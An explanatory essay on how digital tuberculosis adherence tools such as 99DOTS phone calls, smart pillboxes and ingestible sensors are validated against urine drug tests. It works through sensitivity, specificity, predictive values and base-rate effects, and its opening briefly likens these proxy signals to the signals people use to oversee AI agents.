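# Digital tuberculosis adherence monitoring and what it shows about overseeing AI agents by proxy

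## Tuberculosis treatment and the devices that monitor it

Tuberculosis programmes use digital adherence technologies (phone systems, pillboxes, sensors and video apps) to track remotely whether patients take their daily medicine. Most of these technologies record an act close to pill-taking, such as a phone call or the opening of a box, rather than the swallowing itself. *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence* (Zary, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 13 studies of how well they measure adherence (taking the prescribed doses). It identifies only video, and sensors that the patient swallows with the drug, as possible exceptions to this reliance on a nearby act.

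A call or a box opening is a proxy signal, an easily observed event that stands in for the event of interest. The health worker gets a false all-clear when the signal arrives but the patient has not taken the dose, and a false alarm when the patient has taken the dose but no signal arrives. Writers on tuberculosis usually call these errors over-reporting and under-reporting, which suggests that somebody misreported something, but a weak mobile network alone can cause a false alarm.

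An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement at each step. Its overseers can seldom examine everything it did, so they too rely on proxy signals, such as passed tests, activity logs, the agent's written reasoning and its own report that it has finished.

### Six months of daily pills

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection that mostly affects the lungs and spreads through coughing. Drugs cure most cases, but slowly. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended the same six-month regimen for disease without drug resistance since 2010, according to its *Treatment of drug-susceptible TB using 4-month regimens*. Patients take isoniazid, rifampicin, ethambutol and pyrazinamide during a two-month intensive phase, then only isoniazid and rifampicin during a four-month continuation phase. They take the drugs daily, for a total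 of 182 doses over 26 weeks. According to WHO, about 85% of patients finish this regimen successfully. Four-month alternatives now exist, but most research on monitoring concerns the six-month course.

The best evidence that missed doses matter comes from *A patient-level pooled analysis of treatment-shortening regimens for drug-susceptible pulmonary tuberculosis* (Imperial, Nahid and colleagues, 2018), which combined the individual records of 3,405 people from three drug trials. On the six-month regimen, people who missed 10% or more of their doses had unfavourable outcomes at about six times the rate of people who missed none (hazard ratio 5.9). Even those who missed fewer than 10% had 2.4 times the rate. On the four-month regimens, the hazard ratio for people who missed 10% or more was very similar, at 5.7.

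*The importance of adherence in tuberculosis treatment clinical trials* (Vernon, Fielding and colleagues, 2019) reprints the raw counts, which help keep the sixfold figure in proportion. On the six-month regimen, 9% of the 913 people who took every dose had poor outcomes, compared with 16% of the 230 who missed a few doses and 37% of the 43 who missed a tenth or more. The last group is small, and the confidence interval around the sixfold estimate (5.9) runs from 3.3 to 10.5.

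People who skip pills may also differ from people who don't in ways that affect their health regardless of the pills. Vernon and colleagues cite a trial of a lipid-lowering drug in men who had had heart attacks, in which the men with good adherence had equally low mortality whether they took the drug or the placebo. Some of the sixfold difference in tuberculosis could have a similar origin. I don't expect most of it to, because Imperial and colleagues also compared people who took every prescribed dose, some on a seven-day week and some on a six-day week, and the six-day group had 2.7 times the rate of bad outcomes. That comparison is also limited, because the two schedules came from different trials and the interval is wide (1.1 to 6.7).

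The timing of missed doses probably matters as well as the number. Vernon and colleagues argue that a gap early in treatment, while the bacteria are still numerous, is likely to do more harm than the same gap later, and that missing several days in a row can lower drug levels enough to let resistance emerge. This is a good reason to keep a day-by-day record, because a count of leftover pills at the end of the month doesn't show when doses were missed. Resistant cases are also more expensive and harder to treat. *99DOTS* (Cross, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), in which the designers of a phone-based monitoring system describe their own work, puts the drugs for a resistant case at over $1,000, against $40 for an ordinary one, and treatment success at 55% for resistant cases and 82% for ordinary ones.

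### Watching patients swallow

The older way to prevent missed doses is directly observed therapy (DOT), in which another person watches the patient swallow each dose. *Digital adherence technologies for the management of tuberculosis therapy* (Subbaraman, de Mondesert and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to studies in Hong Kong and India in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1991 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted DOT as part of a package that also included the six-month regimen, diagnosis by microscope and systematic reporting of results. Treatment success rose worldwide under the package, but nobody can say how much of the rise was due to DOT.

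In the most common form of directly observed therapy (DOT) in poorer countries, the clinic keeps the drugs and patients go there to take them. According to Cross and colleagues, patients in India had to make more than 40 trips over a course of treatment, with lost work, travel costs and the risk that neighbours or employers would find out about their illness. DOT is also expensive for the health system, and *Wirelessly observed therapy compared to directly observed therapy* (Browne, Umlauf and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the largest single cost of tuberculosis treatment. Staff supervise patients who would never miss a pill as closely as those who are about to stop treatment.

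The evidence that observing patients take their pills improves results is weak. Subbaraman and colleagues cite systematic reviews that found observation no better than letting patients take the pills by themselves, whether measured by cure, relapse or drug resistance. WHO's *Care and support interventions for all people with TB* reports higher treatment success under observation but also slightly more relapse, and a clear benefit for people who also have HIV. The guideline has replaced the phrase "directly observed treatment" with "treatment support". It prefers that this support be given at home or in the community rather than at a clinic, and accepts video as a way to provide it.

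DOT also leaves many doses unobserved. In Alameda County, California, staff watched patients only from Monday to Friday and told them to take their weekend pills alone. *Real-world implementation of video-observed therapy in an urban TB program* (Perry, Chitnis and colleagues, 2021) found that in-person observation verified 54% of prescribed doses in the county, and video 68%. Patients' records listed barely 1% of doses as missed during in-person observation, because staff recorded most of the unwatched doses as self-administered. True adherence during in-person observation could therefore have been anywhere from 54% to nearly 99%.

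Browne and colleagues saw the same calendar effect in a randomised trial elsewhere in California. In-person observation confirmed 63% of daily doses and a swallowed sensor confirmed 93%. Once they excluded weekends, public holidays and doses clinicians had put on hold, the figures were 93% and 96%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In other places, the gaps in observation are not limited to weekends. *Evaluation of directly observed treatment for tuberculosis in the Bojanala health district* reports that, of 88 patients surveyed in that South African district, 54.5% said someone consistently watched them take their pills and 38.6% said nobody did.

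Until 2014, patients in India's tuberculosis programme took their drugs three times a week, and most travelled to a health centre to do so. *Explaining Differences in the Acceptability of 99DOTS, a Cell Phone–Based Strategy* (Thomas, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes how, when the programme switched to daily pills, managers worried that a daily journey would be too much to ask. Patients would have to take the pills at home, and the programme needed some way to monitor whether they did.

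### What each device records

99DOTS, the system India chose, works with the simplest mobile phones. Its name refers to the hope of keeping 99% of the benefits at 1% of the cost. Health staff seal each blister pack in a paper envelope. Pushing the pills out through a perforated flap reveals a phone number. The patient calls it free of charge, and an automated system plays a thank-you message and ends the call. The system identifies the patient by the phone used to call and logs a dose for that day.

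Because a patient could redial yesterday's number, Cross and colleagues tried to make the numbers hard to fake. They printed short, scrambled sequences drawn from only 60 phone numbers. They chose these over a unique code behind every pill because long codes have to be sent by text message or through voice menus, and 72% of the 105 patients they surveyed did not use text messages. Software then looks for the arrangement of packs and days that best fits the patient's calls, and treats any call that fits no pack as an error. In their simulations, which assumed that patients finish one pack before starting another, this method caught over 90% of errors.

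The check became somewhat weaker in use. Only 46% of patients made at least nine-tenths of their calls in the right order, so the designers let them take the pills in any order. Cheaper printing also reduced the number of distinct sequences. The health worker's screen shows only one kind of error, the same number dialled several days in a row. Even the original design only tied the call to an opened compartment, and nobody sees the patient swallow the pills. Cross and colleagues say the calls establish that the patient dispensed the pills and "likely" took them.

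Health workers see the calls on a calendar, with green for days when the patient called and red for days when they didn't. Several red days in a row trigger a text message to staff and put the patient on a list of people to phone or visit. Red days can mean that the patient has stopped treatment or has only stopped calling.

Medication labels, a later relative of 99DOTS, replace the call with a text. *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity* (Alacapa, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of these labels in ASCENT, a group of trials in five countries that tested labels and pillboxes. The patient texts a code from the medicine pack to a free number at each dose. If no text arrives by an agreed hour, the system sends a reminder. As with the calls, nobody sees the patient swallow the pill. A text can also get lost on a bad connection, and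 it is not sent again. The calendar then has a blank even though the patient took the pill and reported it, unless a health worker later calls to ask and enters the dose by hand.

A smart pillbox reports when it is opened, so the patient doesn't have to. *Acceptability of a Digital Adherence Tool Among Patients With Tuberculosis* (Mtenga, Maro and colleagues, 2024) describes a model studied in Tanzania that saves the date and time of each opening to a chip and sends the record to a server using a SIM card. Once a day the box also sends a status message, or "heartbeat", with its identity, battery level, signal strength and any openings it failed to send earlier. A box that reports a healthy battery and no openings has probably stayed shut, whereas a box that reports nothing may only be out of range.

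Pillboxes store a log of openings, so they handle bad networks better than text messages do, but their records can change after the fact. In ASCENT, records of openings that arrived late overwrote whatever a health worker had entered in the meantime. A dose taken on Tuesday could appear missed on Wednesday and taken on Friday, by which time somebody might have phoned the patient about it. Thirty of the 100 patients whom Mtenga and colleagues interviewed by phone reported network problems.

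Opening the pillbox is an imperfect sign that a patient has taken a pill. A patient can open the box and take nothing. A patient who is going away can also take out several days' supply at once and swallow every dose on time, while the box records no openings. In *The use of digital technologies in adherence to anti-tuberculosis treatment*, Fielding, Subbaraman and colleagues list these "pocket doses" among the weaknesses of pillboxes.

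Ingestible sensors detect when a pill reaches the stomach. The sensor in the trial by Browne and colleagues was about a millimetre across and was contained in the medicine. Contact with stomach fluid powers it up, and it signals to an adhesive patch on the patient's torso. The patch sends the data to a phone by Bluetooth, and the phone uploads them to a server. The system is unlikely to record a dose that was not swallowed, because the signal starts with the pill in the body. It can easily raise a false alarm, though, because a swallowed dose goes unrecorded if the patient has taken off the patch or the patch has lost its link to the phone.

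Video is the closest to in-person observation. A health worker either watches live or reviews a clip the patient has recorded. In Alameda County, one coordinator watched most of the clips, within a business day, and staff rejected those in which they could not see the pill. They also rejected most weekend clips because the programme counted only weekdays, so local rules caused part of the gap in the video record. The method requires a smartphone, a data connection and a patient willing to be filmed. Cross and colleagues doubted that most patients in India would have both the phone and the connection, and thought that some women and members of religious minorities would object to being filmed.

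### How to read the accuracy figures

Researchers check how often a proxy signal is right by comparing it with a reference test, a more direct measurement such as a urine test for the drug. They report the results using four standard measures. To illustrate these, suppose a clinic has 100 patients, of whom 90 are taking their pills and 10 are not.

| | Adherent by reference test | Non-adherent by reference test | Total |
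|---|---|---|---|
| Signal classifies as adherent | 72 | 4 (false all-clears) | 76 |
| Signal classifies as non-adherent | 18 (false alarms) | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of adherent people whom the signal classifies as adherent, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-adherent people whom it classifies as non-adherent, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Both measures group people by their true adherence, but a health worker has only the signal. The predictive values group people by the signal instead. The positive predictive value is the share of "adherent" classifications that are right, here 72 of 76, or 95%. The negative predictive value is the share of "non-adherent" classifications that are right, here 6 of 24, or 25%.

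These definitions, which Zary and colleagues use, can confuse readers used to medical tests, where a positive result normally means that something is wrong. In this literature, "positive" means adherent. Low specificity therefore means missed non-adherence. In the invented clinic, four of the ten people who have stopped their pills appear adherent on the screen. Low sensitivity means false alarms, and a nurse who visits all 24 flagged patients will find that 18 have been taking their medicine.

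In this example, the signal classifies 78% of all patients correctly, a measure often reported simply as accuracy. A programme that ignored the devices and assumed that everyone was adherent would score 90%, but would find none of the people who need help. A single accuracy figure therefore gives very little information where most patients take their pills. The invented clinic is realistic. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS, a Novel Cellphone-based Strategy*, Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020) compared patients' own calls with urine tests in India and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 61%.

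Studies also differ in what they count. Some classify each dose as taken or not taken, while others classify each person as adherent or not, which requires a threshold. One pillbox study in the review by Zary and colleagues counted a person as adherent if the box had recorded at least 11 of 12 doses, while others required every dose. Two devices with the same reported sensitivity may therefore have met quite different standards.

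Predictive values also depend on how many patients are taking their pills. In a clinic where only 50 of 100 patients are, a signal with the same 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity classifies 60 people as adherent and is right about 40 of them, so the positive predictive value drops from 95% to 67%. It flags the other 40 patients, 30 of whom have stopped taking their pills, so the negative predictive value rises from 25% to 75% and the flags become worth following up.

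## How researchers check whether the pills were taken

Tuberculosis studies rarely have direct evidence that patients took their medicine. *Measurement of Tuberculosis treatment adherence* (Ramos, Simas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 observational studies and found only five that tested patients' urine for the drugs. Most of the rest relied on patients' own accounts, pill counts or clinic registers.

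Patients can greatly overstate how regularly they take their pills. In *Adherence with isoniazid for prevention of tuberculosis among HIV-infected adults*, 95.3% of a group of South Africans taking isoniazid said they took it daily, but urine tests indicated 28% non-adherence. At a Ugandan hospital, however, 50 of 236 patients admitted to lapses in the previous month, and urine tests identified 15 more (Meissner, Musoke and colleagues, 2002, *The value of urine testing for verifying adherence to anti-tuberculosis chemotherapy*).

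### A colour change in urine

The usual reference test detects isoniazid and its breakdown products in urine. The Indian researchers who evaluated 99DOTS used a commercial kit called IsoScreen, which adapts an older laboratory procedure, the Arkansas method. A syringe draws urine into a small chamber of dried chemicals. According to *Point-of-Care Urine Tests for Smoking Status and Isoniazid Treatment Monitoring* (Nicolau, Tian and colleagues, 2012), the chemicals break open a ring in the isoniazid molecule, barbituric acid attaches to it, and the product turns the sample blue-purple within about five minutes. India's programme combines several drugs in each pill, so a patient who has swallowed the isoniazid has swallowed the others too.

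The colour roughly indicates when the patient last took a dose. According to Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence*, purple or blue suggests a dose in the last 24 hours and green a dose 24 to 48 hours ago. Yellow, which means no colour change, suggests no dose for at least 48 to 72 hours. These boundaries are approximate. The trial report *Effectiveness of a digital medication event reminder and monitor device* uses blue for doses up to 30 hours ago.

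The same Indian team's *Understanding Nonadherence to Tuberculosis Medications in India Using Urine Drug Metabolite Testing* (Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) cites validation studies that counted any colour change as a positive result. In those studies, about 100% of people tested positive 24 hours after a dose, 83% after 48 hours and 11% after 72 hours.

Thomas and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as dependable from 6 to 48 hours after a dose, and a negative result as dependable after 72 hours. Results vary in the first six hours and between 48 and 72 hours, which they call the "gray zone". They excluded the 8% of results for which the patient's phone record showed doses only in those periods. The 6-to-48-hour window is still slightly too long, since about one person in six already tests negative at 48 hours.

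### Unannounced visits on random days

Guerra, Conde and colleagues (2010) point out in *Point-of-care Arkansas method for measuring adherence to treatment with isoniazid* that a patient who expects a urine test can take a pill the day before just to look adherent. The reminder-device trial tested urine every 15 days, so patients could presumably learn the schedule. The Indian team instead made unannounced home visits.

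The researchers recruited patients at clinics in Mumbai, Chennai and Vellore between August 2017 and February 2019, and asked them to consent to a later visit. They then waited at least three weeks, so that any short-lived effect of joining a study could wear off, and used a random number generator to choose the day. To spread the visits over the course of treatment, they randomly assigned patients who were just starting it to a visit in either the first two months or the last four.

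Each patient received only one visit. More visits would have shown how each person's pill-taking changed over time, but people often behave differently once they know somebody is checking (the Hawthorne effect). Guerra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 83% of patients who failed a first urine test passed the next one. A clinic would welcome that improvement, but a researcher who wants to know what patients do when nobody is checking can trust only the first result.

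Of the 650 people tested, 77 (11.8%) had yellow urine. The rate was 16.8% among people with HIV and 7.5% among the others. Because nearly half the cohort had HIV, the overall rate isn't an estimate for India as a whole.

The team also did not test 22% of the 832 eligible patients. Fifty-three refused to take part, and 31 could not enrol because relatives collected their medicine. Another 98 enrolled, but the researchers could not complete a visit in three attempts. Subbaraman and colleagues suspect that these 98 were less likely to be taking their pills. If they were non-adherent at twice the rate of the people tested, the non-adherence rate for everyone enrolled would rise to about 13%. If none of them were taking their pills, which is very unlikely, it would be 23%. Because the study recruited patients at clinics, it also missed anyone who had already stopped coming.

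### Correcting for the test's mistakes

Subbaraman and colleagues give the kit's error rates from studies that compared it with observed doses. It classifies over 99% of people who took a dose in the last day as adherent, and 88% of people who took none for 72 hours as non-adherent. The yellow results in a survey therefore come from two groups, non-adherent people whom the test detects and adherent people who get a false alarm:

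observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate (in most textbooks, the false-positive rate) is the share of adherent people whose urine stays yellow. Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction for an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the test detects 88% of non-adherent people and wrongly flags about 1% of adherent people, an observed rate of 11.8% implies a true rate of (11.8 − 1) / (88 − 1), or 12.4%. That would mean about 81 people in the cohort were non-adherent. The test would have missed ten of them, and about six of the 77 yellow results would be false alarms. The correction is much smaller than the sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

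It is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, which depends heavily on the 1% false-alarm rate. Guerra and colleagues watched patients in Rio de Janeiro swallow their isoniazid and tested them the next day, typically 23 hours later. Five of the 94 had yellow urine, a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. Using 5.3% in the formula lowers the true rate in the Indian cohort to 7.9%, and means that about 32 of the 77 people with yellow urine had been taking their pills.

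I think the right figure is probably between 1% and 5%. Most people taking daily pills in the Indian cohort would have taken a dose more recently than the patients in Rio, so fewer of them should have tested negative. Three of the five false alarms in Rio were also in smokers, and tobacco may interfere with the reaction. But Nicolau and colleagues found in Montreal that the kit tested positive for only 93.2% of people taking isoniazid, and the confidence intervals in both cities end below 99%.

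The Montreal figure also has a weakness, because the study mostly compared one urine test with another. Nicolau and colleagues decided who was taking isoniazid by adding up points for medical records, self-report, an observed dose and a different isoniazid urine strip. Unless a nurse had watched them take a pill, patients could reach the required score only with a positive strip. Two people reading the same samples also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The Indian team had a laboratory technician and a field researcher agree on every colour.

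Yellow results are informative. In the Indian cohort, people with yellow urine had four times the odds of dying or dropping out of treatment. But when the urine test wrongly suggests a missed dose, it can make a device look less accurate than it is. If a patient takes a pill, reports it by phone and then has yellow urine, the study counts the call as a false report of adherence. Because few patients are non-adherent, a few dozen such errors could noticeably lower the measured specificity of 99DOTS.

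### Missed doses that the test cannot detect

The correction assumes that every patient has either taken a dose in the last day or gone three days without one, but many fall in between. Someone who takes a pill every other morning is never more than 48 hours from the last dose. Urine tested in the first 24 hours after a dose will almost always turn purple or blue. During the next 24 hours, the chance of a positive result falls from about 100% to 83%. If it falls steadily, this patient will pass about 96% of tests at random visits while missing half the doses.

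A patient who skips one dose in ten, but never two in a row, will pass the urine test even more often, although Imperial and colleagues linked missing that many doses to much worse outcomes. Thomas and colleagues accept that their urine results probably overestimate daily adherence. The test can detect gaps of several days, and gaps that long may also let drug resistance emerge.

Counting green as a failure raises the number of people counted as having poor adherence in the Indian cohort from 77 to 116, but green is weak evidence of a missed dose. In Rio, 8 of the 94 people who had taken their pill under observation the day before had green urine (8.5%). The share in India was lower, at 39 of 650 people (6%), so all 39 could have been taking their pills every day.

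### Pill counts and orange urine

A pill count covers the whole period since the last refill, which a single urine sample can't do. But a pill missing from the pack may not have been swallowed, since patients can throw pills away to hide missed doses. During the home visits in India, researchers judged by eye whether roughly the right number of pills remained. Of the 77 people with yellow urine, 61 had about as many pills as expected. An exact count might have identified more of the 77 as having missed doses, but the team wanted a method quick enough for a busy clinic. The urine test may also have been wrong for some of the 61, in which case the pill estimate was right.

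Rifampicin, another of the drugs, turns urine orange, so a health worker can check for it by looking. This costs nothing but is much less reliable. Meissner and colleagues found sensitivities and specificities between 55% and 86% for urine colour and a chemical test for rifampicin. Their homemade isoniazid strips had a sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of 96.4%, but they were compared with commercial isoniazid strips, so those figures show only that two versions of the same test agree.

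The choice of reference test can change the result substantially. Zary and colleagues tabulate a study of 37 patients in Tanzania that used three reference tests. Of these patients, 24 were adherent by pill count, 22 by the isoniazid test and only 9 by the rifampicin colour test. Their pillboxes recorded at least 95% of doses for 30 patients. One of the pillbox studies in the review, from China, used only the rifampicin colour test.

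The Tanzanian study, and another from Indonesia, originally used the pillbox as the reference test for judging the other methods. That design can't measure the pillbox's own accuracy, because it treats the box as right by definition. Zary and colleagues therefore recalculated the results with the roles reversed. In Indonesia, the box and the pill count gave different results for 7 of 30 patients. The pill count has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 62% when the box is the reference, while the box has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80% when the pill count is the reference. Both calculations use the same seven disagreements, and neither shows which method was right about them.

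Agreement between the box's record and the pill count is also weak evidence that the patient took the pills. If a patient opens the box, takes out a pill and throws it away, both measures will count the dose as taken. A urine test is better evidence because the drug has to pass through someone's body.

Cost is one obstacle to using urine tests more widely. Subbaraman and colleagues paid about $10 for each imported kit. Testing a patient monthly for six months would cost $60, more than the $40 that Cross and colleagues give for a full course of ordinary tuberculosis drugs. The chemicals are simple and cost about $0.10 per test in today's money, according to a British estimate from 1997. Local laboratories might therefore be able to test urine for far less than the price of a kit. Neither the kit price nor the chemical cost includes the staff time for an unannounced visit.

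Patients can do some of this testing themselves. In *Evaluating a biochemical TB medication adherence test*, Lee, Chen Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,655 photographs of isoniazid test strips used by patients in Argentina. The patients used the strips at home when a phone app prompted them, on a randomly assigned day each week. Of the photographs, 50% showed a positive result and 22% a negative one. Another 27% were failed or inconclusive because the control strip, which shows whether the test has worked, had not changed colour properly.

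## Phone reports compared with urine tests

*Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS* (Thomas, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared patients' calls to 99DOTS with the colour of their urine over the same few days, using the home visits to 597 people in India. A patient counted as adherent by phone if they had called in at least one dose between 6 and 48 hours before the visit, and as non-adherent if their last reported dose was more than 72 hours before it. All the figures here use only patients' own calls, because including doses that health workers entered after speaking to patients changes the results a good deal.

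### From four counts to a nurse's workload

| | Urine test positive (adherent) | Urine test negative (non-adherent) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient called | 368 | 28 | 396 |
| Patient did not call | 157 | 44 | 201 |
| Total | 525 | 72 | 597 |

Of the 525 people who were taking their pills according to the urine test, 368 had called, a sensitivity of 70%. The missing calls from the other 157 were false alarms. Of the 72 who were not taking their pills, 44 had not called, a specificity of 61%, and the calls from the other 28 were false all-clears. The confidence interval for specificity is wide, from 48% to 72%, because only 72 people were not taking their pills.

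A nurse knows only which patients called. Of the 396 who called, 368 were taking their pills, a positive predictive value of 93%. Of the 201 who didn't call, 44 were not taking their pills, a negative predictive value of just under 22% (the paper gives 21%). Thomas and colleagues note that a health worker has to contact about ten patients flagged for not calling to find two who are not taking their medicine.

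If one nurse were responsible for all 597 patients, the system would give her 201 people to contact. Of these, 44 would need help and 157 would have been taking their pills. If she chose 201 patients at random, she would find about 24 who needed help, so the phone reports nearly double the number she finds. But 28 of the 72 non-adherent patients would not be on her list, and she would have no particular reason to phone them.

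The calls classified 412 of the 597 people (69%) correctly. A programme that assumed everyone was adherent would have been right about 88% of them.

Errors in the urine test affect some of these figures more than others. If the test detects 88% of non-adherent people, errs as often for callers as for everyone else, and wrongly flags 1% of adherent people (as in the validation studies), the true specificity of the calls would be about 64% and their negative predictive value 24%. If it wrongly flags 5.3% (as among the patients in Rio de Janeiro), those values would be 83% and 20%. The nurse's two in ten is therefore a fairly firm estimate, but the calls could miss a much smaller share of non-adherent people than it appears, because some of the 28 apparent false all-clears came from people who had taken their pills.

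The participants may have been unusually motivated, but Thomas and colleagues note that they called about as often as the more than 20,000 patients in the wider Mumbai programme.

### How much the predictive values owe to the base rate

The positive predictive value was 93%, meaning that 93% of patients who called were adherent, but most of that figure comes from the base rate, since 88% of all patients were adherent. A call raises the probability that a patient is adherent only from 88% to 93%, and the absence of a call lowers it to 78%.

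Of the non-adherent people, 61% had not called, compared with 30% of the adherent people, so a missing call roughly doubles the odds that a patient is non-adherent. In this cohort, those odds were 72 to 525 overall, or about 1 to 7, and 44 to 157 among people who hadn't called, or about 1 to 3.6. Because the odds were so low to begin with, most of the nurse's contacts are still with people who are taking their pills.

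The subgroups that Thomas and colleagues report show the same thing in real patients:

| Group (number of patients) | Adherent by urine test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With HIV (287) | 83% | 65% | 66% | 90% | 28% |
| Without HIV (310) | 93% | 74% | 48% | 95% | 12% |
| First two months of treatment (203) | 90% | 74% | 48% | 92% | 17% |
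| Later months (394) | 87% | 68% | 66% | 93% | 23% |
| Treated for tuberculosis before (135) | 84% | 73% | 59% | 90% | 30% |
| Not treated before (462) | 89% | 69% | 61% | 94% | 19% |

A nurse following up missing calls would need about 8 contacts to find one non-adherent person among patients without HIV, but fewer than 4 among patients with HIV. Nearly all of this difference arises because non-adherence was more common among patients with HIV (17%, compared with 7% of the others). A missing call raised the odds of non-adherence by a factor of about 1.9 in both groups, so the lower number of contacts is not evidence that the system works better for people with HIV.

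The positive predictive value is misleading in the same way. It was higher among patients without HIV (95% against 90%), even though a call was weaker evidence of adherence in that group because about half of the non-adherent patients had called. Sensitivity and specificity were almost the same whether or not patients had been treated for tuberculosis before, but the negative predictive value was 30% in one group and 19% in the other.

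The differences by HIV status may have little to do with HIV. All the patients with HIV attended HIV clinics in Chennai and Vellore, and all the patients without it attended tuberculosis clinics in Mumbai, so the comparison is also between cities and kinds of clinic. The 48% specificity in Mumbai is based on only about 22 non-adherent people, and its confidence interval runs from 26% to 70%.

Patients called less as treatment went on. In the first two months, 71% had called in the relevant window, compared with 64% later, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Adherence barely changed. Reporting fell more in Karachi, where patients were asked to answer a daily text message after taking their medicine. Mohammed, Glennerster and Khan (2016) report in *Impact of a Daily SMS Medication Reminder System on Tuberculosis Treatment Outcomes* that the response rate fell from 48% in the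 first two weeks to between 20% and 24% in the last two, depending on the length of the regimen.

Specificity in India was 48% in the first phase and 66% in the second, but chance could easily explain the difference because specificity concerns only the non-adherent patients, about 20 people in the first phase and 50 in the second. The published confidence intervals (41% to 55%, and 61% to 71%) are too narrow and overstate the evidence for a rise. They match a calculation that uses all 203 and 394 patients.

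### A different cut-off

Subbaraman and colleagues used the same cohort to examine how the result depends on the rule for interpreting the calls. They counted how many days each patient did not call, out of the day of the visit and the two days before it. Only 138 of 608 patients had called on all three days.

| Days without a call, out of three | Patients | Non-adherent by urine test |
|---|---|---|
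| 0 | 138 | 9 (6.5%) |
| 1 | 211 | 11 (5.2%) |
| 2 | 68 | 10 (14.7%) |
| 3 | 191 | 37 (19.4%) |

Patients who missed one call in three days were no less likely to be taking their pills than those who missed none. Patients who missed two or three were less likely to be, but even among those who hadn't called at all, four out of five were taking their pills. Nurses can see much more than three days of the calendar, so the team also tried using two weeks of calls, but this worked no better.

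They then set the cutoff between one and two missing days, which gives the calls a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 70%, almost the reverse of the earlier figures. The calls now identify more of the non-adherent people but also flag 259 of 608 patients instead of 201 of 597, and the negative predictive value falls to 18%.

Subbaraman and colleagues compared measures using the area under the curve, which depends less on the choice of cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen non-adherent person has a worse score than a randomly chosen adherent one, with ties counted as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. For a measure with only two possible results, the area is the average of sensitivity and specificity. That average is about 0.65 under either rule, so changing the rule reduced false all-clears but increased false alarms, without making the signal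 more informative.

### Asking the patient

During the same home visits, researchers asked patients when they had last missed a dose, with answers ranging from "never" to more than three months ago. They also asked about each of the previous four days and looked at the remaining pills.

| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Area under the curve |
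|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99DOTS calls over three days | 61% | 70% | 94% | 18% | 0.65 |
| When did you last miss a dose? | 78% | 52% | 92% | 24% | 0.65 |
| Recall of the last four days | 97% | 23% | 90% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Estimate of remaining pills | 89% | 21% | 89% | 20% | 0.55 |

The question about the last missed dose has the same area under the curve as the calls, although it takes a few seconds to ask and needs no phone, printed envelope or software. It misses more non-adherent people than the calls do, but wrongly flags fewer adherent people. The positive predictive values are again nearly useless for choosing between the measures, because 88% of the group is adherent and even the pill estimate, which is barely better than chance, reaches 89%.

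Any admission of a missed dose, however old, counted as a warning, and the urine test results supported this. Tests were negative for 19 of the 47 people (40%) who said they had missed a dose in the past week, 20% of those whose last admitted missed dose was between two weeks and three months ago, and 8% of the 483 who said they never missed a dose. Subbaraman and colleagues suspect that patients find it easier to admit to an old lapse than to a recent one.

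The four-day recall results fit that explanation. Of the 77 people with negative urine tests, 59 said they had taken every dose in the last four days, so the question identified only 23% of them. Only 36 people admitted missing a dose, but half of them had negative urine tests. A nurse with time to contact only 36 people would therefore find about 18 who were non-adherent by contacting those who admitted missing a dose, compared with six or seven by choosing at random from the list of people who hadn't called.

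Asking more questions did not help much. Combining the last-missed-dose question with four-day recall and the pill estimate raised specificity from 52% to 58%, lowered sensitivity from 78% to 72%, and left the area under the curve at 0.65.

Replacing the calls with a question calls for care, because patients may be less frank with the nurse who manages their treatment than with the researchers who asked these questions in their homes. In Karachi, where research staff also asked the questions, Mohammed and colleagues compared patients' answers with 159 urine tests. Among people who said they had taken their medicine in the past 24 hours, 17% had not, according to the test. The sample was not random, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often patients there falsely said they had taken their medicine.

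In *Validation of indirect tuberculosis treatment adherence measures in a resource-constrained setting*, Mkopi, Range and colleagues compared three indirect measures with the urine test in Tanzania. A single question about doses missed in the last two days came out best, which seems at first to contradict the poor result for recall. They ranked the measures by diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that an adherent person passes divided by the odds that a non-adherent person does. The two-day question had a ratio of 40.3.

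A question can have a high diagnostic odds ratio even if it misses most non-adherent people, provided that it wrongly flags almost no adherent people. In the Indian data, four-day recall missed 77% of the non-adherent people, yet its odds ratio was about 9, while that of the calls was under 4. Patients in Tanzania may have been more candid, or two days may be easier to remember than four, but the odds ratio alone doesn't show how many non-adherent people the two-day question would find.

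### Tanzania, the Philippines and newer data

Two other studies compared 99DOTS calls with urine tests, and Zary and colleagues tabulate both. Efo, Onjare and colleagues (2021) studied 197 patients in a mining region of Tanzania and counted patients as adherent by phone if they had called in the previous 48 hours. Of the 179 patients with positive urine tests, 138 had called (77% sensitivity). Of the 18 with negative tests, 11 had not called (61% specificity). A missing call correctly indicated non-adherence in 11 of 52 cases (21%), very close to the Indian result.

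In Metro Manila, Alacapa, Morales and colleagues (2020) found that phone calls had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 0% for detecting adherence. The specificity means very little because only two of the 103 patients had negative urine tests. Both had called, so the calls identified no one who needed help. The six patients who had not called were all taking their pills. The calls still classified 92% of patients correctly, the best accuracy of any 99DOTS study in the review.

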